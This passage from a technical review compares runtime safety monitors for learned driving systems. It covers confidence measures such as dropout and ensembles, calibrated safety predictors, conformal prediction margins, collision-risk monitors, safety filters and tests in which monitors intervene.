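Decision confidence can be higher or lower than the probability of staying safe. If every version of the network steers straight at a stationary lorry, decision confidence is 100% but the probability of staying safe is close to zero. If 60% of the versions steer right around an obstacle and 40% steer left, confidence in steering right is only 60%, although both paths are safe.

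Researchers can estimate both decision confidence and safety by sampling. To be within θ of the true value with probability 1 − γ, they need more than ln(2/γ) / (2θ²) samples. At 95% probability, an error of at most 0.05 requires 738 samples, and an error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445. Estimating decision confidence to within 0.05 therefore requires 738 passes for every camera image, far more than the 32 that Grewal and colleagues found sufficient for dropout. Estimating safety to within 0.05 requires 738 simulated drives of the same scenario. This is feasible in testing, but a car on the road has no exact simulation of the traffic around it.

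### Predicting safety from recent images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained a separate predictor that needs no such simulation. It uses the most recent images and control commands to estimate the probability that the car will be in a safe state k frames later. In one design, an encoder compresses each image, a forecaster predicts the compressed scene k frames ahead, and an evaluator judges whether that scene is safe. A simpler design predicts safety directly from the recent images. The formal target covers only the state at frame k, so a car that leaves the track and returns before then counts as safe.

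The researchers tested the predictors on a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car, called a donkey car, that steers from camera images. Safety meant staying on the track for the racing car and staying in the right-hand lane for the donkey car.

The network's raw probability needs calibration. The researchers compare predictions with outcomes on data held out from training and learn a correction. If the car turned out to be safe in 70% of the cases with a raw probability of 0.9, the correction changes 0.9 to 0.7. The table gives results for the same direct predictor on both cars. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

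| Car | Frames ahead | Unsafe outcomes predicted as safe | Calibration error before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 27% | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Racing car | 120 | 39% | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| Racing car | 180 | 54% | 0.139 | 0.009 |
| Donkey car | 30 | 26% | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| Donkey car | 60 | 37% | 0.181 | 0.061 |
| Donkey car | 90 | 43% | 0.280 | 0.075 |

Before correction, the probabilities became less reliable as the horizon grew. Correction almost eliminated the error for the simulated car but worked less well for the physical one. It cannot add information that the images do not contain. At 180 frames, the racing car's probabilities were accurate on average, yet the predictor missed more than half of the unsafe outcomes when it had to choose between "safe" and "unsafe". A forecast can become vaguer at longer horizons and still be well calibrated, like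 a weather forecast that approaches the seasonal average.

According to the abstract, designs with a separate forecaster do better over long horizons. For the racing car at 180 frames, all four such designs missed about 35% of unsafe outcomes, compared with 43–54% for the direct predictors. Only one of the four had a higher F1 score than the direct predictors, so whether the claim holds depends partly on the measure.

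Mao and colleagues also add a margin of error to their predictions. They group similar predictions, repeatedly draw random samples from each group and measure the gap between the average predicted probability and the share of safe outcomes. They set the margin to cover 95% of these gaps. It averaged 0.09 for the racing car, so a prediction of 0.80 would typically become a range from 0.71 to 0.89. On test data, the margins covered 96% of the gaps for the racing car and 99% for the donkey car.

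This guarantee applies to averages over groups of similar predictions, and only if new data resemble the data used to set the margin. We can infer little from it about any single moment. Mao and colleagues' method fixes each group's margin in advance, although they suggest that the range would widen on unfamiliar drives. If snow caused the predictor to output 0.99 by mistake, that prediction would get the usual margin for values near 0.99, however unfamiliar the snow was.

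Training such a predictor also requires examples of danger, while an ensemble monitor can be trained and given a threshold using normal driving alone. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) uses simulated systems partly because real-world data rarely contain safety violations. For the donkey car, people had to label more than 10,000 images, which took 5 to 10 hours. Collecting thousands of collisions with a full-sized car would cost much more than repeatedly driving a small car across a lane line.

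## Comparisons of confidence with direct prediction of collisions

A trained detector needs labelled examples of danger, which are worth collecting only if the detector catches more dangerous situations than a confidence alarm does. Three groups have built monitors that predict harm directly, and one of them also tested confidence measures on the same planners with the same labels. The confidence measures did much worse than direct prediction, even when compared with a geometric rule that needed no training.

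### Unusual inputs that stay safe

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that a system can receive an unusual input without breaking any safety rule. Their example is cartpole, a standard exercise in which a small neural network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A run counts as safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 time steps. The researchers changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, which produced motions absent from the network's training.

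On average, the network performed well with lighter and heavier poles but did worse as gravity increased. Under many of these settings, the pole stayed up even though the motion was far less likely given the training data, so an alarm for unfamiliar motion would have raised false alarms in many runs. The example does not test whether such an alarm would miss dangers.

Lin and colleagues therefore monitor the safety rule itself, using a *robustness value* that is positive when the system obeys the rule and negative when it breaks it. For a car that must stay at least a distance c from every obstacle, the value is the car's smallest distance from any obstacle over the next five time steps, minus c. A second neural network forecasts those five steps from the previous five. If the car's smallest forecast distance from a wall is 0.50 metres and c is 0.30 metres, the predicted value is 0.20 metres.

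### A margin that adapts to past errors

The forecast can be wrong, so the monitor needs a safety margin. *Conformal prediction* derives one from past errors. Engineers collect forecasts with known outcomes, measure how much each one overestimated safety, and choose a margin large enough to cover 90% of them. That margin will be enough for at least 90% of new forecasts if they come from the same conditions. On an unfamiliar road, the errors may be larger and the margin too small.

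*Adaptive conformal prediction* keeps adjusting the margin during the drive. At each time step, the monitor does the following:

1. It forecasts the next five steps and computes the predicted robustness value ρ̂.
2. It takes the forecast from five steps earlier, whose outcome it now knows, and records the error R = ρ̂ − ρ, where ρ is the true value. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
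3. It sets the margin C so that a share 1 − δₜ of the recorded errors lie at or below it.
4. It sets eₜ to 1 if the latest error exceeds C (a miss) and to 0 otherwise.
5. It updates δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ), where δ is the accepted share of misses and γ controls the speed of adjustment.
6. It raises an alarm if ρ̂ is smaller than C.

Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. A miss lowers δₜ from 0.1000 to 0.0955, which widens the next margin slightly, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes cancel one miss, so the share of misses settles at one in ten. In the example with a predicted value of 0.20, a margin of 0.12 does not trigger an alarm. If the forecasts get worse and the margin grows to 0.25, the same prediction does trigger one.

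The guarantee holds under any conditions, but only as an average over time. With these settings, the margin will be large enough in at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of T time steps, or 79.5% over 200 steps and 89% over 2,100. The misses can still fall in the moments before a crash. The margin also adjusts slowly. If only δₜ changes, it takes 20 consecutive misses to move the margin from the 90th to the 99th percentile of the recorded errors.

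### Two racing cars

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars, each with a steering network that had learned by trial and error. The first, a small F1Tenth racing car, used 21 lidar rays to steer through a square of hallways 1.5 metres wide. The researchers made its input unfamiliar by removing up to five rays or adding noise. The second car drove on a two-lane track. Its network was trained with one other vehicle on the track and then tested with up to five. The monitor raised an alarm if it predicted that this car would come within 5.4 metres of another vehicle.

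The table gives recall and precision for the hardest versions of each test. Robust conformal prediction is an earlier method that allows for a limited change in conditions.

| Method | F1Tenth, five rays missing | F1Tenth, noisy lidar | Race car, up to five others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast without a margin | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Conformal prediction | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
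| Robust conformal prediction | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

The full method also gave nearly the longest warning possible, 4.75 to 4.93 steps out of five. With noise or extra traffic, the adaptive margin raised recall and lowered precision. When rays were missing, it did not improve recall, and the whole gain over ordinary conformal prediction came from retraining. To retrain, the monitor saves the trajectories it forecast badly, sorts them into groups and trains a new forecaster for each group. In the tests with missing rays, the retraining gave 80% of the weight to errors on drives that ended in a crash. The monitor that reached 94% had therefore already been trained on crashes under the same kind of fault.

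Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the map, the car's state and every obstacle without error, so the missing rays affected only the steering network. On a real car, the fault would probably affect the monitor too. None of the methods in the table is an out-of-distribution detector, so the racing results don't show how much better direct prediction is than an alarm for unfamiliar inputs.

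### RiskMonitor against rules and dropout

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) included confidence measures in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their monitor, RiskMonitor (first posted as CATPlan), attaches to a finished end-to-end planner without changing it. Such planners represent their plan and each road user as lists of numbers called *tokens*. RiskMonitor takes the tokens for the plan and the other road users and estimates the probability that the plan leads to a collision.

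The labels come from the *collision loss*, the part of a planner's training that penalises paths too close to other road users. A plan counts as a collision if it passes within one metre of where another road user actually was during the next three seconds. The researchers used nuScenes, a collection of real drives in which annotators marked the surrounding objects. The recorded cars did not crash, but the planners' proposed paths counted as collisions in 7.4% to 8.1% of the moments, depending on the planner.

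According to Xiong and colleagues, a concurrent risk predictor called Redoubt assumes exact knowledge of objects and lanes. RiskMonitor instead uses what the planner perceived, including any errors.

They compared it with three scores that need no training on collisions:

- The *rule* applies the label's own formula to the planner's forecasts and checks whether the planned path comes within a metre of any road user's most likely path.
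- The *Gaussian mixture* treats each road user's possible paths as a blurred cloud of positions and computes the chance that the car's outline overlaps one.
- *Monte Carlo dropout* measures how widely the plan's endpoint scatters over repeated passes.

The results depend heavily on the version of the paper. The table shows ROC-AUC (0.5 is equivalent to random guessing) with UniAD as the planner. NeuroNCAP is a simulator that redraws recorded street scenes and stages near-collisions in them.

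| Monitor | nuScenes, earlier version | nuScenes, latest version | NeuroNCAP, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.504 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.563 | 0.760 | 0.782 |
| Rule | 0.542 | 0.79 | 0.798 |
| RiskMonitor, tokens only | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.776 |
| RiskMonitor, tokens and geometry | – | 0.903 | 0.872 |

In the earlier version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues reported that the rule and the Gaussian mixture were barely better than guessing on UniAD. In the latest version, both are competitive. The planners use different conventions for the positions and times of their forecasts, and Xiong and colleagues now check these conventions against the true positions. A mismatch in these conventions in the earlier version probably explains much of the change.

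The advantage of reading tokens alone is less certain against the stronger rule. RiskMonitor's token-only design did not differ significantly from that rule on average precision, a metric similar to PR-AUC, for any of the four planners tested. The newer design, which adds each road user's position relative to the plan at six future moments, beat the rule on ROC-AUC for all four planners and on average precision for three.

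Dropout remained weak in both versions. On nuScenes, its average precision was 0.116, compared with about 0.08 for random scores and 0.618 for the newer RiskMonitor. Using ten passes instead of four raised its ROC-AUC only from 0.640 to 0.667.

### The same ensemble with two different scores

The latest version also tests ensembles of five planners, which provides the clearest comparison in the paper. Xiong and colleagues computed several scores from the same five plans. The spread of the plans' endpoints, an ordinary confidence score, had a ROC-AUC of 0.599 on UniAD and 0.627 on VAD. They also applied the rule to each planner's own forecasts and counted how many of the five predicted a collision. This count had a ROC-AUC of 0.815 on UniAD and 0.700 on VAD.

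The ensemble therefore contained information about danger that the spread of endpoints did not capture. Five plans can end close together and all lead to a collision, just as the five models agreed on driving towards a stationary lorry.

Disagreement about the distance to other vehicles may be more useful. Another score, the average clearance across the five plans minus its standard deviation, reached 0.780 on UniAD and 0.748 on VAD. Because this score combines clearance with disagreement, the contribution of each cannot be determined from these results.

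These ensembles were less varied than the ones that worked well in the Udacity simulator. The five versions of UniAD shared frozen perception layers and differed only in their forecasting and planning layers. They could therefore produce different plans for driving around a cyclist, but their detections of the cyclist would be nearly the same.

### Objects that the planner missed

Direct prediction also depends on perception. Across the four planners, 10.6% to 20.7% of the collisions involved an object the planner had not detected. Xiong and colleagues set the newer RiskMonitor's threshold so that it raised a false alarm in 10% of safe moments. On UniAD, it caught 78.8% of the collisions with detected objects but only 17.5% of those with undetected ones.

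On VAD, the corresponding figures were 69.8% and 75.0%, so the weakness is not universal. UniAD passes only the objects it tracks to the monitor, whereas the monitor for VAD receives the 100 strongest candidates, including some too weak to count as detections. If UniAD tracks nothing, RiskMonitor raises no alarm, even when an undetected vehicle is very close. The nuScenes results for UniAD therefore leave out 1,369 of the 6,019 recorded moments.

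### False alarms and automatic braking

Xiong and colleagues also counted alarms as events, treating a run of consecutive alarms as one. At one false alarm every two minutes, the newer RiskMonitor caught between 34% and 54% of the collision episodes, depending on the planner. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, it caught between 71% and 84%. Drivers would not tolerate either rate if the alarm triggered hard braking. The validation recordings last only 50 minutes, which is far too short to measure a rate such as one false alarm an hour.

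In NeuroNCAP, Xiong and colleagues connected the alarm to the brakes. The abstract of the earlier version of their paper reports a 66.5% improvement in collision avoidance, which is the relative fall in the collision rate from 68.7% to 23.0%. NeuroNCAP's developers had published the 68.7% figure for UniAD with a correction step that moves the plan away from detected objects. For the latest version, Xiong and colleagues reran that system, which gave a collision rate of 63.9%, and also let the rule trigger the brakes.

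| Staged collision | No monitor | Rule | RiskMonitor, tokens only | RiskMonitor, tokens and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 36.6% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 0.6% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Vehicle from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

The newer RiskMonitor reduced collisions by 63%. The rule reduced them by 48%, about three quarters as much, without any training on collisions. Nearly all of RiskMonitor's advantage came from oncoming vehicles, where the rule hardly helped.

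The test barely penalizes false alarms, because every scenario stages a threatened collision and the car stays stopped after the first alarm. Xiong and colleagues call the braking a proof of concept. They did not test braking triggered by dropout or ensemble spread, so the experiment does not measure how often the car would collide if a confidence alarm controlled the brakes.

### A probe trained on simulated failures

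RiskMonitor learns from paths that would have led to a collision, whereas *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses failures that happened. Liang, Lou and colleagues ran three planners on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, and recorded collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They labelled every frame in the two seconds up to a failure as dangerous. They used 132 routes for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing.

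The monitor, called the Structured Representation Probe, reads the planner's tokens for other road users, for the car itself and for the map. It gives each token a score ℓ, a weighted sum of the token's numbers, with a separate set of weights for each of the three groups. It then combines the N scores as follows:

g = τ log[(1/N) Σ exp(ℓ / τ)]

A final step turns g into a value between 0 and 1. The constant τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If 49 tokens score −4 and one scores 3, averaging the scores gives a risk of about 2%, while this formula gives about 30%. One threatening vehicle can therefore stand out among many harmless ones. Computing the risk score takes at most 2.7% of the planner's own running time.

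None of the baselines is a plain uncertainty score such as dropout or ensemble spread. The closest is *temporal consistency*, which measures how much the plan and controls change from one moment to the next. It resembles confidence because an unstable plan may indicate uncertainty, and it needs no examples of failure. The other two were built to assess consequences. Task-Aware Risk varies the traffic around the car and measures the effect on the plan, while Task-Relevant Failure Detection compares the plan's cost under different forecasts of what others will do.

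The table gives ROC-AUC, followed by the share of failures with at least one alarm in the preceding two seconds. Each monitor was allowed to raise false alarms in at most 5% of safe frames.

| Monitor | DriveTransformer | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal consistency | 0.715 / 51% | 0.751 / 57% | 0.810 / 72% |
| Task-Aware Risk | 0.570 / 43% | 0.506 / 34% | 0.677 / 74% |
| Task-Relevant Failure Detection | 0.496 / 32% | 0.520 / 49% | 0.639 / 67% |
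| Structured Representation Probe | 0.833 / 50% | 0.868 / 73% | 0.853 / 71% |

The probe had the best ROC-AUC on every planner, but UniAD was the only planner on which it warned of clearly more failures than the other methods. On DriveTransformer, it warned an average of 0.70 seconds ahead, compared with 0.63 seconds for temporal consistency, counting missed failures as zero.

The share of failures with an alarm is a weak measure, because a failure counts as detected if the monitor flags just one of the 40 frames before it. A monitor that flagged each frame at random with a probability of 5% would raise at least one alarm before 87% of failures. Real alarms cluster in consecutive frames, which lowers this figure, so the measure favors a score that flickers over a steady one. The share of dangerous frames flagged is more informative. On DriveTransformer, the probe flagged 30% of these frames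 and temporal consistency flagged 14.5%.

Temporal consistency, a simple measure of instability, also had a higher ROC-AUC on all three planners than both baselines built to assess consequences. This is the strongest evidence here for confidence signals over direct prediction of harm. The comparison is less certain because Liang and colleagues adapted the baselines to their own setup, and the score for RiskMonitor's rule rose from 0.54 to 0.79 between versions of one paper.

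The DriveTransformer probe relied most on the tokens that describe the car's own motion and intentions. When Liang and colleagues deleted these tokens from the probe on a new set of routes, the share of failures with an alarm fell from 68% to 41%. Deleting the tokens for other road users lowered it only to 63%. Advani compared monitors on VAD and also found much of the useful information in the car's own behaviour.

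### Whether the comparison is fair

These monitors differ in what their builders had to supply:

| Monitor | Required besides the driving model |
|---|---|
| Rule | The planner's forecasts for other road users |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Several passes through part of the network |
| Ensemble spread | Five trained planners |
| Lin and colleagues' monitor | Recorded trajectories, exact positions, and new recordings for retraining |
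| RiskMonitor | Drives with the later positions of road users marked |
| Structured Representation Probe | Recorded failures of the same planner |

The trained monitors have an advantage over dropout because they were trained on the same kind of label used to evaluate them. The rule lacks this advantage but still beat dropout on UniAD, by 0.79 to 0.64 on nuScenes and by 0.80 to 0.50 on NeuroNCAP. A lack of training on danger therefore cannot explain most of dropout's weakness. A better explanation is that the spread of planned endpoints does not account for where other road users will be.

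However, RiskMonitor's definition of danger favours the rule because it covers only closeness to other objects. A plan that leaves the road and crosses an empty field counts as safe. Ensembles predicted road departures well in the Udacity simulator. The two sets of results are compatible if the spread of a model's answers predicts lane departures fairly well but collisions poorly.

There is some evidence that a detector trained on known dangers will miss new ones, which could be an argument for using confidence instead. Lin and colleagues' adaptive monitor caught 90% of violations under familiar conditions. Without retraining, it caught 56% with five lidar rays missing, although it caught 96% with noisy lidar. The Structured Representation Probe did well on new routes, with a ROC-AUC between 0.77 and 0.92, but the planners, simulator and types of failure were the same as in training. RiskMonitor's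 NeuroNCAP tests used new scenes but the same three types of collision as its training. None of the three studies tested on a type of collision that was absent from training, such as collisions with stationary vehicles after training only on oncoming and crossing ones.

There is also little evidence that confidence transfers better than direct collision prediction. UniAD had trained only on ordinary nuScenes drives, so a monitor that responds to unfamiliar scenes should have done well on NeuroNCAP's staged collisions. Dropout did no better than guessing there, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.63. Its score may have been high in both the safe and the dangerous moments of these scenes, in which case it could still distinguish the scenes from ordinary drives. Comparing its scores on the two datasets would show whether this is true.

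The confidence measures in these tests were also limited. Dropout affected only one layer of UniAD's planning network, and the ensembles shared their perception layers. Xiong and colleagues did not test reconstruction error or distance from the training data. Either measure might flag a strange vehicle that UniAD fails to detect. RiskMonitor caught only 17.5% of collisions in such cases, so a useful experiment would test both measures on those collisions alone.

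Engineers can also combine the two approaches. The newer RiskMonitor uses the planner's confidence in each detected object and the probability of each forecast path, as well as the distances. Xiong and colleagues did not test how much these inputs contribute. With this design, low confidence in a detected vehicle can raise the estimated risk more when the vehicle is near the planned path than when it is parked across the street.

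## Driving tests in which the monitor can intervene

Xiong and colleagues connected RiskMonitor to the brakes, and it prevented many staged collisions, but they did not test a confidence score this way. Other researchers have let confidence change what a simulated car does. Some of these cars avoided every collision, while others completed fewer routes than a car with no monitor.

### Choosing another action when unsure

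*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) used an ensemble of networks to choose manoeuvres on a simulated highway. Each network estimates the value of every manoeuvre, and the spread of the estimates for a manoeuvre measures the uncertainty about it. In one test, a speeding vehicle was approaching in the left lane. A single network changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also rated the lane change highest, but its uncertainty about that manoeuvre was above 0.025, which exceeded the limit. Its uncertainty about staying in lane and braking gently was about 0.015, so the car did that until the other vehicle had passed.

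*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (2020) used a similar ensemble and switched to a safe fallback action whenever uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The fallback prevented all collisions in conditions like those in training, and almost all when surrounding vehicles drove faster than in training.

These are the best results for confidence as a trigger. However, both agents choose among a few manoeuvres and do not plan from camera images, so neither study tests what happens when a camera-based model fails to detect a vehicle.

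### A safety filter that depends on confidence

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, use confidence to adjust how cautious a *safety filter* is, rather than to trigger an on-or-off alarm. A safety filter checks each command from the driving model and changes it if necessary. It has a monitor that measures the remaining safety margin, a fallback that can keep the car safe, and a rule for combining the fallback with the model's command.

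They tested the idea on a simulated F1Tenth racing car. Its fallback is to brake to a stop with the wheels straight, fully left or fully right. The monitor calculates h, the clearance from the edge of the track if the car carried out the best of these three manoeuvres. The filter then applies the command closest to the driving model's that satisfies this condition:

h(next step) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now)

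The constant γ is the largest share of the clearance that the car may use in one step. If the clearance h is 1 metre, the car must have at least 0.92 metres left at the next step when γ = 0.08, and at least 0.45 metres when γ = 0.55. After three steps, using the maximum share each time, the car would have 0.78 metres left in the first case and 0.09 metres in the second.

Confidence comes from the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the driving model's lidar observations. γ falls from 0.55 at full confidence to 0.08 as confidence approaches zero.

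The filter guarantees safety only while its assumptions hold, including the one about tyre grip. While they hold, every value of γ is safe, so a misleading confidence score can only make the drive take longer. A smaller γ gives the car extra room when the assumptions fail. According to Borquez and Fisac, this works only if the driving model is more likely to act unsafely when its confidence is low, and if its confidence is low where the filter's assumptions fail.

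The driving model was trained on five tracks with left-hand corners of at most 85 degrees. The researchers tested it on three tracks with corners of up to 135 degrees, including right turns. They ran each method for 60 laps with the grip that the filter assumed and 60 with much lower grip, which the filter had no information about.

| Filter | Crashes, assumed grip | Lap time | Crashes, low grip | Lap time |
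|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

With low grip, the permissive filter also failed to finish two laps in time. Setting γ from the model's confidence avoided those failures and all ten crashes. But the cautious filter was equally safe and only 2–4% slower, so speed was the only advantage of using confidence over the cautious filter in this test.

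The second condition also held partly by luck. The autoencoder cannot detect grip. Confidence fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low grip happened to make the filter's calculations wrong at the same corners. On an icy bend with a familiar shape, confidence could stay high, and the filter could therefore stay permissive. Driving the five training tracks with low grip would test this. Borquez and Fisac call their results preliminary.

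### Confidence against other checks in traffic

*AutoAgent0* (2026) tests an uncertainty monitor in simulated traffic. The driving model is SparseDriveV2, an end-to-end planner that scores many candidate paths. The test routes come from Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark that pairs each ordinary route with a version containing something unusual, such as animals crossing the road. The researchers used 40 routes to calibrate the monitor and drove the other 160 once with each method.

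The table shows the driving score and the share of routes completed successfully. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for infractions. A route is unsuccessful if the car has a collision, commits a traffic violation or runs out of time.

| Added to the planner | Driving score | Success, ordinary routes | Success, unusual routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7 | 75.0% | 52.5% |
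| Distance rule | 69.5 | 66.2% | 45.0% |
| Model-predictive control, speed only | 67.7 | 55.0% | 42.5% |
| Model-predictive control, speed and steering | 62.7 | 65.0% | 47.5% |
| Uncertainty monitor | 67.6 | 60.0% | 32.5% |
| AESOP | 51.0 | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.6 | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| AutoAgent0 | 80.7 | 82.5% | 85.0% |

The distance rule brakes the car when it gets too close to another road user. Model-predictive control uses a model of how the car and nearby objects move to repeatedly calculate the best controls for the next few seconds. AESOP uses a language model to choose a response when the scene looks unusual.

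The planner succeeded on 42 of the 80 unusual routes without help, but on only 26 with the uncertainty monitor, the lowest number in the table. A confidence alarm should be most useful on these routes. The monitor raised the driving score from 70.3 to 74.5 on ordinary routes but lowered it from 63.1 to 60.7 on unusual ones.

The signal may not be the only cause of the lower success rate, because the distance rule and both versions of model-predictive control also reduced it. In one example, a car under model-predictive control braked for an obstacle and then stayed stopped until time ran out. The comparison does not list collisions separately, so the uncertainty monitor may have prevented some crashes on routes that the car then failed to finish.

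AutoAgent0 checks the planner's proposed paths against objects found by a separate detector. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or passing the obstacle, and the same rules check the new path. Tests on all 200 routes show what each part contributes:

| Parts in use | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
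| With path checks | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With path checks and corrected detections | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Path checks prevented most collisions, but the car often could not continue. Recovery manoeuvres let it finish more routes but also led to some additional collisions. Much of AutoAgent0's lead over the uncertainty monitor therefore comes from its ability to do more than slow down after an alarm.

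The simulator also pauses while AutoAgent0's vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, which a real road would not allow. The median wait is 4.18 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to cover about 58 metres. The path checks don't need a new answer from the model at every step, but a real car would need a separate system to keep it safe while it waited for one.

### A warning that did not last

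In one test, a pedestrian was in the car's lane. The planner hit the pedestrian both when it drove alone and when it had the uncertainty monitor. The distance rule, model-predictive control and AutoAgent0 all avoided the collision.

The uncertainty monitor uses the planner's 32 highest-scoring paths. Its score rises when the planner rates many paths about equally and when the best path scores only slightly higher than the next. If the monitor's score stays above about 0.923 for three consecutive updates, the monitor slows the car at 2.5 metres per second squared. It releases the brakes after five low-risk updates. Before the collision, a warning appeared but lasted fewer than three updates, so the monitor did not intervene.

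The trigger rule failed here because it discarded a correct warning. A rule that needed only one update would have requested braking, but it would also react to every momentary jump in the score. If each update had an independent 1% chance of crossing the threshold, a one-update rule would start about 720 false alarms an hour at 20 updates a second, compared with one every 14 hours for the three-update rule.

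The signal probably failed too, because a useful danger signal should stay high for longer than 0.15 seconds, the time three updates take at that rate, while the car is driving towards a pedestrian. Under a rule that required only one high-risk update, a single warning followed by five low-risk updates would have made the car brake for about 0.3 seconds and slow by less than 3 km/h. A looser trigger would have helped only if the warning had returned or had come early enough for that small drop in speed to matter.

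The score measures how far the planner ranks one path above the others, which doesn't show whether that path is free of obstacles. AutoAgent0 could reject the path even if the planner's confidence had not dropped.

Even a lasting warning might not have stopped the car, because all six alternative methods could replace the planner's path only with one that passed the checks and scored higher. In a test with animals crossing the road, the distance rule triggered a braking request, but the planner's path scored higher and the car kept going. The uncertainty monitor did not intervene in that test. Recording the raw uncertainty scores on every route and replaying them with different trigger rules would show how many collisions each rule could have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

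### When acting on an alarm is worthwhile

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of response matters in simulated robot arms. They saved the robot's state during a task, then tried different responses from that point. They also calculated the false-alarm rate at which stopping and starting again becomes worse than never intervening.

One monitor caught 88% of failures, which occurred in 13.7% of attempts. Acting on its alarms would have been worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in at most 1.0% of successful attempts, but it did so in 7.25%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the limit would be only 2.0–3.3%, because most attempts would have succeeded without intervention. The monitors passed 61 of 75 tests of detection and timing, but none of the 15 comparisons established that acting on their alarms was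 better than never intervening. Using a scripted recovery instead of a restart reduced the extra loss from intervening by a factor of 3 to 13, with no change to the monitors.

Those limits do not apply directly to cars. Every failure in the robot tests was a timeout, so a missed failure wasted time but hurt nobody. More unnecessary braking is acceptable in a car if the monitor prevents serious crashes. The calculation still shows how a monitor can detect failures well and yet make the whole system worse.

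A fair test also has to show that the alarm came at the right moment. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes a monitor for model-predictive control, not for a network's confidence. Its developers reran 85 simulated scenarios with full braking from the alarm onward, which prevented the collision in all but three. They had not yet run a control with the same braking at moments without an alarm, so early braking alone may account for part of the benefit. The racing-car test needs a similar control, such as a filter that becomes cautious at every sharp corner regardless of confidence.

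### When more training makes the monitor less effective

A driving model and monitor that perform well together may not do so after engineers retrain the model. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) saved five versions of an end-to-end driving model during training in CARLA. They paired each version with the same monitor, which detected obstacles with lidar and triggered emergency braking. The monitor did not use confidence or learn from data.

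Each version drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed every crash with the monitor allowed to brake during the last two seconds. The monitor's *coverage* is the share of these crashes it prevented. The table compares the second version with the fifth, which had more training.

| Traffic | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
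|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The fifth version was safer than the second without the monitor but crashed more often when both had it. With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version caused 26% fewer crashes than the second without the monitor and 18% more with it.

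For example, suppose a driving model gets into 100 dangerous situations over some distance. In 80 of them, the car approaches an obstacle in plain view, and the monitor prevents a crash in 90% of these. In the other 20, something appears suddenly, and the monitor prevents a crash in only 20%. The car therefore crashes 8 + 16 = 24 times.

More training cuts the plain-view situations to 30 but makes the model drive less cautiously, so the sudden ones rise to 30. The model now gets into only 60 dangerous situations, but the car crashes in 27 of them, 3 in plain view and 24 sudden. Coverage has dropped from 76% to 55%, although the monitor has not changed.

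Coverage can fall without the car becoming less safe. If the number of sudden situations had stayed at 20, coverage would still have fallen, to 62%, but there would have been only 19 crashes. The car becomes less safe only if training adds enough situations that the monitor handles badly to outweigh the other situations that training removes.

Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. The simulated car was far more dangerous than any real one, and the fifth version with the monitor was still safer than the first. The test also left out crashes that the monitor might cause by braking. Even so, engineers cannot measure coverage once and assume it still applies after retraining. Using the second version's coverage for the fifth would have underestimated the average crash rate by 39%.

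Confidence monitors could be especially vulnerable to this problem. The 2020 intersection study suggests using uncertainty to choose which situations the agent should practise next. This is a sensible way to improve a driving model, but if it works, it removes the failures the monitor would have caught. A larger share of the remaining failures would then occur when the model is confident.

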